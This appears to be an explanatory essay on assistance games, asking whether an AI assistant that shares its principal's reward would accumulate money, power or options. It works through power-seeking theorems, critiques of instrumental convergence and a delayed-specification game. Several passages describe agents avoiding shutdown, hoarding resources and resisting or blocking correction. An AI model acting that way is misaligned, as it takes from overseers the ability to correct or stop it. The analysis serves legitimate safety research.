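# Would an assistance-game AI gather resources for the person it serves?

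## The assistance game and what gathering resources means in it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that acts on the person's behalf. Both players receive the same reward, the person's own, but only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the AI system has to work it out from what she does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and the model is also called CIRL, after the paper's title. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that, strictly speaking, CIRL is only the simplest kind of assistance game, but other researchers mostly use the two names interchangeably. The person is called the principal, written H, and the AI system is called the assistant, written R for "robot".

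The assistance game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from a record of their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using this approach to build a helper. First, a robot that watches a person have coffee every morning will learn that coffee is rewarding, and if it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of making some for her. The assistance game avoids this by making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective. Second, the older methods assume that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

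The paper also compares its model with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design wages for employees who have desires of their own. The assistant in an assistance game has no such desires, so any problem between the two players arises because one knows something the other does not. The assistant therefore has no use of its own for money, computing power or influence, but it might still gather them because they can help it serve the person.

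### The pieces of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

For example, suppose the principal wants either a greenhouse or a workshop, and the assistant does not know which. The game lasts two rounds, and the assistant controls an account that starts with one unit of money. In each round, the assistant can spend everything in the account on one of the buildings. In the first round, it can instead invest the unit, which gives it three units in the second. Meanwhile, the principal can pick up a glass catalogue or a timber catalogue, which costs her nothing.

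| Symbol | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world, which both players see | the money in the account, what stands built, the round |
| Aᴴ | the principal's possible actions | pick up the glass catalogue or the timber catalogue |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's possible actions | spend on the greenhouse, spend on the workshop, invest |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the transition function: how likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions | one unit, once invested, becomes three for certain |
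| Θ | the reward space: every reward parameter θ that the principal might have | greenhouse, workshop |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the shared reward, a number that depends on the state, both actions and θ | the units that go this round into the building θ names |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior: probabilities for the starting state and for θ | one unit in the account; each building has probability ½ |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 0.9 |

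The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. The principal sees θ and the assistant does not, though both know the prior. In every round, the two players observe the current state and choose actions, both receive the reward, and each sees what the other did. The transition function then produces the next state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses the same components, but the principal acts first in each round and the assistant replies after seeing her action.

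The assistant "receives" the reward in the sense that its actions are supposed to maximise it, but it does not observe the reward. In the formal definition, its behaviour can depend only on past states and actions. If it could observe the reward, it could learn what she wants by spending one unit on a greenhouse.

The definition also keeps θ the same for the whole game, but real people's preferences are less stable. Hadfield-Menell described two ways to interpret θ to Filan. If θ is what a person would want overall, in roughly the sense of a moral philosopher's account of welfare, it may well be constant, but the person probably doesn't know it from the start. If θ is closer to how the person feels on a given day, they probably do know it, but it changes. Later models relax either the assumption that θ is constant or the assumption that the person knows it from the start. For example, *Provably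 Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interaction in which the principal's private information has a separate index for each round.

### What an optimal policy pair is

A policy is a complete rule for acting. For every history a player might have seen, it fixes what that player does next, and the principal's policy πᴴ can depend on θ as well. Any two policies together have a value, which is the discounted reward that they bring on average:

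E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

A policy pair is optimal if no other pair scores higher on this measure. The measure averages over chance events in the world and over the possible values of θ, with each value weighted by its prior probability. An optimal pair can therefore serve a principal badly if the prior gives little weight to people like her.

An optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they could agree on everything before the principal learns θ. In the example, they might agree that the glass catalogue means "greenhouse". The reverse code would work just as well, so there is more than one optimal pair. If the principal uses one code and the assistant follows the other, the principal will get the wrong building every time.

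There are worse arrangements that neither player can improve alone. Suppose the principal picks a catalogue at random and the assistant ignores her choice. The assistant could learn nothing from a random choice, and the principal loses nothing by choosing randomly when the assistant ignores her. Each policy is a best response to the other, but the money goes to the wrong building half the time. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves the general point with a small grid world. Two equally likely kinds of principal have the same preferences except about lava, which one likes exactly as much as the other dislikes it. If the principal chooses at random among equally good demonstration routes, the assistant can't tell whether she likes lava. The players do strictly better if they use the choice of route as a signal.

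A statement such as "in the optimal pair the assistant invests" therefore describes a well-coordinated team, and does not predict what a given product will do with a given customer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in the published version of their paper that nobody can program both players, and Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards assistance games primarily as an analytical tool. The tool is still useful for the question of resources, because if even the ideal team has a reason to accumulate money, that reason does not come from a bug or from bad faith.

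### Why the state and the belief are enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant can act optimally without keeping its full history of observations, even after watching its principal for a year. In some optimal pair of policies, the assistant's actions depend only on the current state of the world and its belief, meaning the probabilities it now assigns to the different values of θ. The principal's actions in that pair depend on the same state and belief, and on θ.

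The proof replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees the states and actions that both players see, but not θ. Each round, the coordinator issues an action for the assistant and a decision rule for the principal, such as "if you want the greenhouse, pick up the glass catalogue; if the workshop, the timber one". The principal applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies because it can simulate the assistant, which has no private information, and the principal's only private information is θ, which the decision rule takes as input. The players can also reproduce any coordinator policy, because each can simulate the coordinator and carry out its own part.

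The remaining problem has a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. Researchers call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An older theorem shows that an optimal decision-maker in a POMDP needs only the probabilities over the hidden state, and the hidden part here is θ. These probabilities are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that nothing else in the record would improve the decision.

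The AI updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and the size of the update depends on the principal's policy as well as her action. If the players have agreed on the code, her choice of the glass catalogue raises the probability of "greenhouse" from ½ to 1, but if she picks at random, the same choice leaves it at ½. Lazarski and Fisac identify this dependence on her whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

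The problem is smaller after the reduction but still large. In the general problem of two players with separate observations, each has to keep track of what the other believes, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. Here the principal can work out the assistant's belief, but the coordinator still has to choose among |Aᴿ| × |Aᴴ|^|Θ| combinations each round. That comes to 12 in the greenhouse example, and it would be 3,072 with ten possible buildings instead of two, even with no new actions. Lazarski and Fisac describe exact planning as intractable in general and look for special cases in which one round is enough to reveal the goal. They also point out that if the assistant knows θ from the start, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem in which one planner controls both sets of actions.

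The result implies that what the assistant should do next doesn't depend on whether it earned the three units in the account, received them as a gift or took them from somebody. The exceptions are when the state records where the money came from, or when getting it has changed the assistant's belief about θ.

### Resources and power

The tuple has no symbol for resources or power, so resources have to be part of the state. A resource is anything in the state that expands what its holder can bring about, such as money, computing power, access to a building or influence over a committee. In the 2016 definition, the assistant has the same list of actions in every state, so a resource does not add actions. Instead, it changes what those actions do, through the transition function. For example, the assistant can always choose "spend on the greenhouse", but that action builds nothing if the account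 is empty.

Power is the more general idea. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and someone in handcuffs has little of it. Their formal measure, written POWER, is an average of optimal value over many reward functions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that some options cannot be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. For example, three units that buy only glass are worth more than two units that buy anything if the goal is a greenhouse, but they are worth nothing if the goal is a workshop.

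Both works concern a single agent. When there are two players, we also have to specify whose power is growing, and "the assistant gathers resources" can mean three different things.

The assistant may enlarge its own holdings. It invests, and the three units are held in an account that only it can draw on. Most of the worry about AI systems that accumulate things is about this case. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, tries to formalize that worry. Tarsney describes their model, which has no principal, as one in which an agent distributes resources over the regions of its world and the distribution determines what new resources it has at the next step.

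The assistant may also increase the principal's holdings by investing the unit and paying the proceeds into her account. Some researchers would make this kind of help the objective itself. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose AI agents whose explicit task is to empower humans, and they also treat the balance of power between humans and AI agents as something to manage. *Learning to Assist Humans Without Inferring Rewards* likewise describes assistants trained to empower people, as an alternative to the assistance game. Lazarski and Fisac, however, call an assistant's policy empowering when the principal can convey and achieve any of her possible goals, whatever the assistant believed at first, and a policy can meet that definition without adding to anyone's account.

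The assistant may also become able to do more without holding anything new. Suppose it takes a course in bricklaying and can then do with one unit what used to take three. Tarsney counts information, cognitive enhancement and open options as sources of power alongside resources, and none of these three would appear in a record of the assistant's holdings. In the basic game, the assistant can gain little power through information, since both players see the whole state and the only thing left to learn is θ. It can gain more in extensions such as *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024), where the players see only part of the world.

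In the greenhouse example, all three routes can put three units of work into the right building, provided the principal can spend as well as the assistant can. The shared reward in the table counts only units of work on that building, so it gives all three the same score. But the principal may see large differences between them. She might not mind a skilled assistant with no money, but object strongly to one that has more money than she does.

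Two questions remain. The first is whether an assistant that plays its part in an optimal pair would gather resources in any of these senses, and under what conditions it would stop. The second is whether the game can represent a principal's wish about the assistant itself, such as a willingness to accept a smaller greenhouse in exchange for a less powerful assistant, and whether the assistant would then act on that wish. The game represents what the principal wants only through the parameter θ, which affects play only through the reward R and the assistant's beliefs about θ.

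## Why a shared reward makes resources worth gathering

Suppose the principal has told the assistant, truthfully and completely, that she wants a greenhouse, so it already knows θ. The game is then ordinary planning, with her reward as the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a version of the game in which the principal first demonstrates what she wants and the assistant then acts alone. Once it is acting alone, the assistant does best by maximising the average of the rewards it still thinks she might have. If it already knows θ, that average is her actual reward.

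Because the assistant shares the principal's reward, anything that would help her get what she wants is also useful to the assistant, provided the assistant can use it. If she wants a greenhouse, for example, the assistant has a reason to get money for the glass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though their objectives don't mention teaching or learning. The shared reward likewise gives the assistant a reason to gather resources, even if its objective doesn't mention them.

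In the greenhouse example, an informed assistant invests its one unit, because spending it at once brings a reward of 1, while investing it and spending three units in the second round brings 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

### What a resource is worth

Write V\*(s) for the optimal value of a state s, meaning the discounted reward that the best policy would bring on average from s onwards. Let s + r be the same state with an extra resource r in it. Having the resource is then worth V\*(s + r) − V\*(s). If the assistant must give up a reward of c now to have the resource next round, its net gain from gathering is

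γ [V\*(s + r) − V\*(s)] − c

In the example, an assistant that spends its unit at once enters the second round with an empty account, worth 0. If it invests the unit, it enters with three units, worth 3, but gives up an immediate reward of 1. The net gain from investing is 0.9 × (3 − 0) − 1 = 1.7.

The gain can become very large in a longer game. If there are ten rounds and the money triples each time the assistant invests it, the best plan is to invest nine times and spend 19,683 units in the tenth. The assistant hoards for nine rounds even though it is perfectly loyal and perfectly informed, and the principal has no greenhouse until the last round. If the game never ends and the money can triple forever, there is no best plan, because building one round later always beats building now. This result depends on a reward that counts every unit equally and on growth without limit, neither of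 which is realistic.

### Why extra resources cannot hurt, and when they can

Economists use the term free disposal when an owner can discard something, or leave it unused, at no cost. Under free disposal, an extra resource cannot lower optimal value, because the assistant can ignore the resource and follow any plan it could have carried out without it. Adding plans to a set cannot make the best one worse, so V\*(s + r) ≥ V\*(s). Singh (2022), in *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, illustrates the point with Mark Twain's story, in which the prince can put on rags whenever he likes but the pauper cannot become a prince without the prince's consent. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to free information, since an agent that has learned something can still act as if it had not.

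The argument assumes that the assistant can leave the resource unused without consequences, which is false if the resource costs money to store or attracts thieves. It also assumes that the principal doesn't mind the assistant having the resource. If she does mind, holding the resource and ignoring it scores worse than following the same plan without it.

Tarsney quotes an objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds the thesis that power is useful uninteresting because "cost-free" abilities are, by definition, never a disadvantage. Tarsney concedes that the mathematics is elementary but thinks that it has consequences. Suppose a resource lets an agent make whatever it wants a little more likely. Then any agent that maximises expected utility, and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, will strictly prefer to have the resource and will accept some risk to get it. Tarsney suggests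 that money, energy and computing power come close to this description, although he admits that the claim involves a good deal of idealisation.

The acceptable risk can be high. If the investment in the greenhouse example fails with probability p and leaves nothing, investing is worth 2.7 × (1 − p), which is more than 1 when p is below about 63%. An assistant with this reward would therefore accept a 60% chance of losing all the greenhouse money. A principal who would not accept that risk has a different reward from the one in the example, and an assistant that knew her θ would know this.

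### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The greenhouse calculation concerns one goal. Turner and colleagues asked whether something similar holds for most goals. They consider a single agent in a finite Markov decision process, a planning problem with a limited number of states in which the agent can always see which state it is in. In full, their definition of the POWER of a state s is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

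Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose the principal's money can go to a boatyard, which builds only boats, or to a builder, who can build either a greenhouse or a workshop. Whatever is built lasts forever. If the reward for each of the three results is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a contract with the boatyard has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw, while a contract with the builder has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws.

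The theorems about optimal behaviour use a different count, based on rearranging the same rewards among the outcomes. If the boat, the greenhouse and the workshop get the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible orders. The boat gets the highest reward in two of them. One of the builder's two products gets it in the other four, which makes the builder the better choice in those cases. Turner and colleagues generalise this to cases that meet two conditions. The options after one action must contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The agent must also have no other route to either set. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. Their claims about "most" reward functions refer to this count, which gives every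 rearrangement the same weight.

Turner and colleagues' main theorem applies when γ = 1, where the agent maximises only its average reward in the long run. Such an agent tends to end up in the part of the environment that offers the most long-run possibilities. Shutdown offers only one, since the agent can't go anywhere else afterwards, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from a nearby ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system. The tendency depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. When γ = 0, only the next state matters, and if the rewards are independent and identically distributed, having more options later makes no difference.

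Turner and colleagues qualify this result by noting that real tasks usually hide part of the state from the agent and that trained systems rarely behave optimally. They also show that the action with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one action leads to a POWER of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the second is optimal with probability ⅔. This can happen because POWER measures how much an agent could achieve on average, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is the best one.

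The theorems also do not cover the accumulation of resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### When the reward belongs to one person

In an assistance game with a known θ, the reward comes from the principal's preferences, not a random draw. If she wants a boat, her preferences are among the two orders out of six that favour the boatyard, and her assistant should sign with the boatyard even though that contract has less POWER. An assistant that knows what she wants has no reason to keep other possibilities open just in case, but an uncertain assistant does. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) shows that an agent that learns its objective late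 should stay able to complete many plausible objectives.

The assistant still has a reason to invest, because three units build more of the greenhouse than one. It can work this out from the principal's reward, without asking what most other rewards would favour. So the argument that a well-informed assistant gathers resources doesn't depend on Turner and colleagues' theorems, and objections to the theorems don't automatically count against it.

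A real person's reward could also make gathering resources more or less attractive than a random reward would. People trade, so money helps with most of what they want, whereas a random reward over states gives no special importance to things money can buy. But people also care how they get things, and a random reward is unlikely to include a dislike of theft.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds his criticism on this last point. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means are useful for a wide range of ends. Thorstad splits this into separate claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that having certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. "Catastrophic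 Goal Pursuit" adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore denies that Goal Realization establishes Goal Pursuit. He also argues that the leading arguments for the catastrophic version fall well short of establishing it.

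An agent can decline something useful because it has other goals that matter more. But when an assistant's job is open-ended help, meaning help with whatever the principal wants for as long as she wants it, the shared reward is supposed to contain all the principal's goals, including any objection to robbing banks. The net gain from gathering a resource therefore already accounts for competing goals, and if it is positive, an optimal assistant gathers the resource. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because we cannot infer from the usefulness of money how much of it the assistant would take or from whom.

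He also has three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' results in arguments about catastrophic risk:

- The theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, while the step from there to accumulating resources has little argument behind it. For an assistant with a known θ, the missing step is the calculation of the net gain, and someone has to do that calculation for each case.
- Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would then choose to go there and count sheep. If that conclusion seems absurd, the count was not a good guide to shutdown either.
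- An agent acts on the values it has, and rearrangements of those values do not move it. Someone who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her is not at risk of robbing her merely because the opposite values would favour it.

The objections about Dreamland and rearranged values seem to me to be valid criticisms of counting over reward functions, but an informed assistant acts only on the one reward it has. Thorstad himself observes that seeking POWER is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity, and an assistant that invests to build a bigger greenhouse is a small example.

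Tarsney accepts more than Thorstad does. He proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, in the sense that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. But he doubts how much this helps us predict what an agent will do, because power doesn't give a ranking for every pair of options. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will mainly want protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please will mainly want to make the few excellent ones more likely. This objection no longer applies when θ is known, because V\* then ranks every option. It still matters to an outsider who has to regulate or compete with the assistant without knowing what its principal wants.

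In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly selected desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans may reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An assistant could have a similar reason to leave the glaziers in business.

How far a helper would go depends on whose losses the reward counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which agents trade only when trade gains them more than taking resources by force. These agents spare the places where humans live only if their utility function values the state of those places. The shared reward gives weight to the principal's home to the extent that she cares about it, and to her neighbours' homes only if she cares about those as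 well.

### When an informed assistant would not gather

Under the same formula, the assistant should not gather resources if the game will end before the investment pays out, as it would with only one round left. An impatient assistant also has less reason to gather. In the greenhouse example, it invests only if 3γ is greater than 1, so it spends at once when γ is below ⅓. Neither condition does much to prevent gathering when the job is open-ended help, which usually has a long horizon.

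The assistant has less to gain from gathering resources when its task is bounded. Suppose the greenhouse needs exactly one unit and more money adds nothing. Spending at once is worth 1 and investing is worth 0.9, so the assistant builds immediately. Investing pays only if the greenhouse can use more than about 1.1 units. Most everyday requests are bounded like this. But a limit on the task doesn't always limit the resources worth having, because the assistant may want them as insurance. If a one-unit greenhouse survives the winter seven times in ten and a three-unit greenhouse survives 99 times in a hundred, spending at once is worth 0.7 and investing is worth about 0.89. Gallow's finding about chance would lead us to expect this kind of choice. Someone who asks for a single greenhouse and cares a lot about its surviving may therefore have given her assistant a reason to gather resources.

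Gathering resources can also be a mistake if it has serious drawbacks. In the original example, the assistant would stop investing if doing so reduced the principal's reward by more than 1.7 units in some other way, such as through paperwork, worry or harm to a friend. The bank robbery is another example. These drawbacks restrain the assistant only if the reward includes them, so a perfectly informed assistant takes them into account by assumption.

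Other people may also react. The basic game has only two players, so everyone else's behaviour must be part of the transition function. Suppose other households' assistants invest as well, and the extra money triples the price of glass by the second round. Three units will then buy only what one unit buys now, so investing is worth 0.9 and the assistant does better to spend at once. Free disposal can also fail because of how others react. If a rival attacks the principal because of the size of the assistant's account, leaving the money unspent does not help her.

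Tarsney points out that one person's power need not reduce another's. In a group of friends who would each happily go along with anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power at least partly depends on another's lack of it. In a world with many strong actors, seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life, so he expects us to learn relatively little about agents there from the general usefulness of power. But an assistant that could get close to absolute power would have little to fear from rivals, and Tarsney argues that the chance of such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless the downsides were very large or their prospects were already very good without it.

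## How not knowing the goal changes the value of resources

Most assistants will start with only a rough idea of what their principals want. This uncertainty can raise or lower the value of resources to them, depending on whether they expect to learn the goal in time to use what they have gathered.

### Ignorance now and ignorance later

Suppose again that the principal is equally likely to want a greenhouse (goal A) or a workshop (goal B). The numbers are new, and there is no discounting. At date 1, the assistant can either work on one project, which earns 6 if it is the right one and 0 if it isn't, or gather resources, which earns nothing yet. At date 2, it completes a project. The right one is worth 4, or 9 if the assistant gathered resources at date 1, and the wrong one is worth 0.

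| When the assistant learns the goal | Average reward if it works at date 1 | Average reward if it gathers at date 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before date 1 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 | work |
| At date 2, before it picks a project to complete | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 | gather |
| Never | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | work |

Not knowing the goal at date 1 reduces what the assistant gives up by gathering resources, but still not knowing it at date 2 reduces what those resources are worth. If the assistant knows the goal from the start, gathering means giving up the 6 it could have earned at date 1 for an extra 5 at date 2, so it works instead. If it doesn't know the goal at date 1, it would pick the wrong project half the time, so gathering means giving up only 3 on average. It still gets the extra 5 if it learns the goal by date 2, so gathering is better. If it never learns the goal,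 it will also waste half of what it gathered, which reduces the extra to 2.5 and makes working better.

The principal may also have only some chance r of naming her goal by date 2. Working is then worth 5 + 2r and gathering is worth 4.5 + 4.5r, so the assistant gathers when r is above 20%. If she is certain to name her goal, but the assistant already thinks that one goal has probability b, working on that goal is worth 6b + 4. The assistant then gathers if b is below about 83% and otherwise works on that goal.

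The resources the assistant gathers also have to be useful for either goal. Suppose it can gather only glass, which raises the value of completing a greenhouse to 9 but leaves the workshop at 4. Gathering is then worth 6.5 on average, less than the 7 from working. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives the assistant a reason to collect all-purpose resources (Tarsney's examples are money, energy and computing power), but much less reason to collect glass.

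### The delayed-specification game

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli generalise the case in which the assistant learns the goal later. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver with no customer, who may wait where he can quickly reach many likely customers, and to a restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before any customers arrive.

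The delayed-specification game has finitely many states. Both players see the current state, and the reward depends only on that state. The reward space contains every possible way of assigning rewards to states, and D is the assistant's probability distribution over these assignments. The principal can communicate, but her actions do not change the state. At a random time t, which does not depend on anything that has happened in the game, she truthfully announces her complete reward function. Until then she does nothing, so the assistant learns nothing about what she wants.

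After the announcement, the assistant should simply follow an optimal policy for the reward it has heard. What it should do beforehand is harder to settle, and the paper calls the rule for that period the prefix policy. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove (Theorem 2.7) that the value of a prefix policy, scaled by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) E[ Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) ] + E[ γᵗ⁺¹ POWER_D(sₜ, γ) ]

where R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over D. The left-hand term is the average reward that the assistant collects up to the announcement. The right-hand term is its ability, at the moment of the announcement, to pursue whichever goal the principal names.

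The proof splits the rewards at time t, when the true reward is announced. Before t, the assistant's behaviour cannot depend on the true reward, so it earns R̄ on average. From t onwards, it earns the optimal value V\* for the announced reward. Averaging V\* over D gives POWER, apart from a scaling factor and the reward for the current state, which moves into the left-hand term. In the two-date example, the same split gives working 3 before the announcement and 4 afterwards, and gathering 0 before and 9 afterwards.

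The distribution D is better justified here than in the power-seeking theorems, because it describes the assistant's uncertainty about what one person wants. In the theorems, D described a random agent's goals, and Thorstad could object that an agent acts on the values it has. For the assistant, a resource adds to POWER only if it would help with something the person might want.

If every state has the same average reward, or if γ = 1, the best prefix policy maximises only expected discounted POWER. If every state has the same POWER, the best policy maximises only average reward. Maximising average reward also becomes optimal as the expected wait for the announcement grows without limit, just as working is best for the assistant that never learns the goal.

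### A fixed chance of learning the goal at each step

The problem becomes simpler if the principal has the same probability p of announcing her goal at every step. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove (Theorem 2.9) that the assistant can then behave, until the announcement, like an ordinary planner with the known reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V\*_R(s, γ)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. With probability 1 − p, the assistant stays ignorant and collects the average reward of the state. With probability p, it hears the goal and can collect the optimal value from that state onwards. The discount factor is lower than γ because the period of ignorance may end at any step.

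This makes the computation much easier, because planning with a hidden reward is PSPACE-hard in general, while ordinary planning has efficient algorithms. With a constant p, the time already spent waiting also doesn't help predict how much longer the wait will last, so a rule that depends only on the current state is enough. If the designers know only the expected number of steps in the wait, the paper recommends setting p to 1 divided by that number.

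Even a small p can give the assistant a strong reason to prepare, because V\* adds up all future rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the assistant can reach a state where it could earn 1 at every step forever, whatever the goal turned out to be. The optimal value of that state is 10. If p is 0.1, being in that state adds 1 to R′, while an average reward of 1 in the current step adds only 0.9.

Uncertainty about the goal can increase the amount worth holding, but that amount stays finite if the possible tasks are bounded. Thorstad's point that a resource's usefulness doesn't determine how much of it an agent would take also applies to preparation. Suppose the greenhouse needs 2 units of glass, the workshop needs 3 units of timber, and more of either would add nothing. An assistant that can shop after the announcement needs at most 3 units of money. If the shops will be closed by then, it has reason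 to hold 5 units of materials, which is more than either building requires.

### A message that the assistant cannot block

In the delayed-specification game, the principal's announcement of her goal always reaches the assistant, whatever resources it has gathered, and the assistant cannot delay it. All the POWER the assistant builds up will therefore eventually serve her true goal. This is not guaranteed with real assistants, especially if they control the principal's money and means of communication.

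Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli themselves warn that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximise its own POWER in some environments. If the agent shares its environment with people, it may stop them from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective, or go so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

An assistant that plays the game as intended has no motive to block the message. In the two-date example, expecting to hear the goal at date 2 raises the best average reward from 5 to 9. The danger comes from an agent that treats its current estimate of the goal as final, because it would see correction as an obstacle. If it had spent its time gathering resources, it would also be better able to resist.

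The game also leaves out any use the principal herself might have for resources, since her actions don't affect the world. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers an agent that shares its surroundings with a person and receives a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. For most distributions of future tasks, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere, which means departing from the default course of action even when its current task doesn't require it. In the paper's example, the agent takes food away from the human because it can't use the food for a future task once she has eaten it. In an assistance game, R̄ would account for her losing the meal, but only to the extent that the assistant thinks she wants to eat.

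### An agent with no present goal

A post on the forum LessWrong, *resource gathering and precorriged agents*, describes an agent whose only motive for now is to gather resources. In the simplest version, the agent has an even chance of wanting as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible. An observation it can't influence, such as a signal from a distant galaxy, will determine which. Until then, making a paperclip is as likely to be bad as good, so the agent doesn't care about paperclips. But it wants resources, because they will help it create or destroy paperclips later.

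What counts as a resource still depends on the goals the agent might end up with. The post gives the example of a committee that sets the proper number of paperclips in the world. The agent would very much want to be its president, but would have little interest in the committee for staples. To get an agent that gathers resources more generally, the post spreads the probability over many different utility functions and gives each one the same probability as its exact opposite. The agent then has no present preferences, but it still accumulates resources for when it knows what to do.

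In terms of Theorem 2.7, R̄ is zero in every state for this agent, so only POWER matters. For an assistant with sensible beliefs about a person, R̄ is not zero everywhere. The assistant may not know whether she wants a greenhouse or a workshop, but it thinks she is more likely to want her house repaired than burnt down. It therefore has useful things to do while it waits, and these compete with gathering resources.

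The post also proposes combining a present goal with a motive to gather resources for possible future goals, balanced by a constant C that the designer can choose freely. In the delayed-specification game with a constant chance p of learning the goal, p and the possible rewards determine the balance. A designer who adds a larger bonus for resources than this balance implies will get an assistant that over-prepares by the principal's own standards.

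### What the gridworld tests measured

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested their way of scoring agents in two gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves one square at a time or stays still. In one, called Options, the agent should reach a goal square without pushing a crate into a corner where the agent can't get it back out. In the other, called Damage, the agent should reach the goal without bumping into a person pacing back and forth. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

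The experiment compared an ordinary agent, which maximised the reward for being on the goal square, with a conservative one, which used attainable utility preservation. This method subtracts a penalty when an action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well the agent could pursue other goals, in this case 20 randomly generated ones. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, explains the motivation with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment, which stays broken even if the designers correct the robot's reward immediately afterwards.

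To score the agents, the researchers supposed that someone corrected each agent after ten steps. They added the reward that the agent had earned by then to the best reward it could still achieve, with both measured by a goal that neither agent had seen. They did this for 1,000 randomly generated goals in each gridworld:

| Gridworld | Goals for which the conservative agent scored higher | Its average advantage | Its median advantage |
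|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | 1.22 | −0.03 |

The conservative agent was clearly better in Options, where a careless push permanently closes off possibilities. In Damage it scored higher for slightly fewer than half the goals, and its average was positive because of large wins on a minority of them. The researchers say they don't know why the results for Damage look different.

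They also scored the agents on a goal that rewarded reaching the goal square and penalised the side effect. The conservative agent was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage, which they call unsurprising because its method was meant for such cases. When they reversed that goal, making the side effect desirable, the conservative agent was behind by only 2 and 20 points, having kept the ability to pursue both a goal and its opposite.

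These tests measured whether the agents preserved their options, not whether an optimal assistant would accumulate resources. Neither map contains anything like money that an agent could build up. The conservative agent's penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent using this method would be penalised for tripling its money. A variant that penalised gains in average ability and rewarded losses behaved exactly the same way before the correction. In a world with something worth accumulating, the penalty and the game's optimal solution could lead to opposite behaviour.

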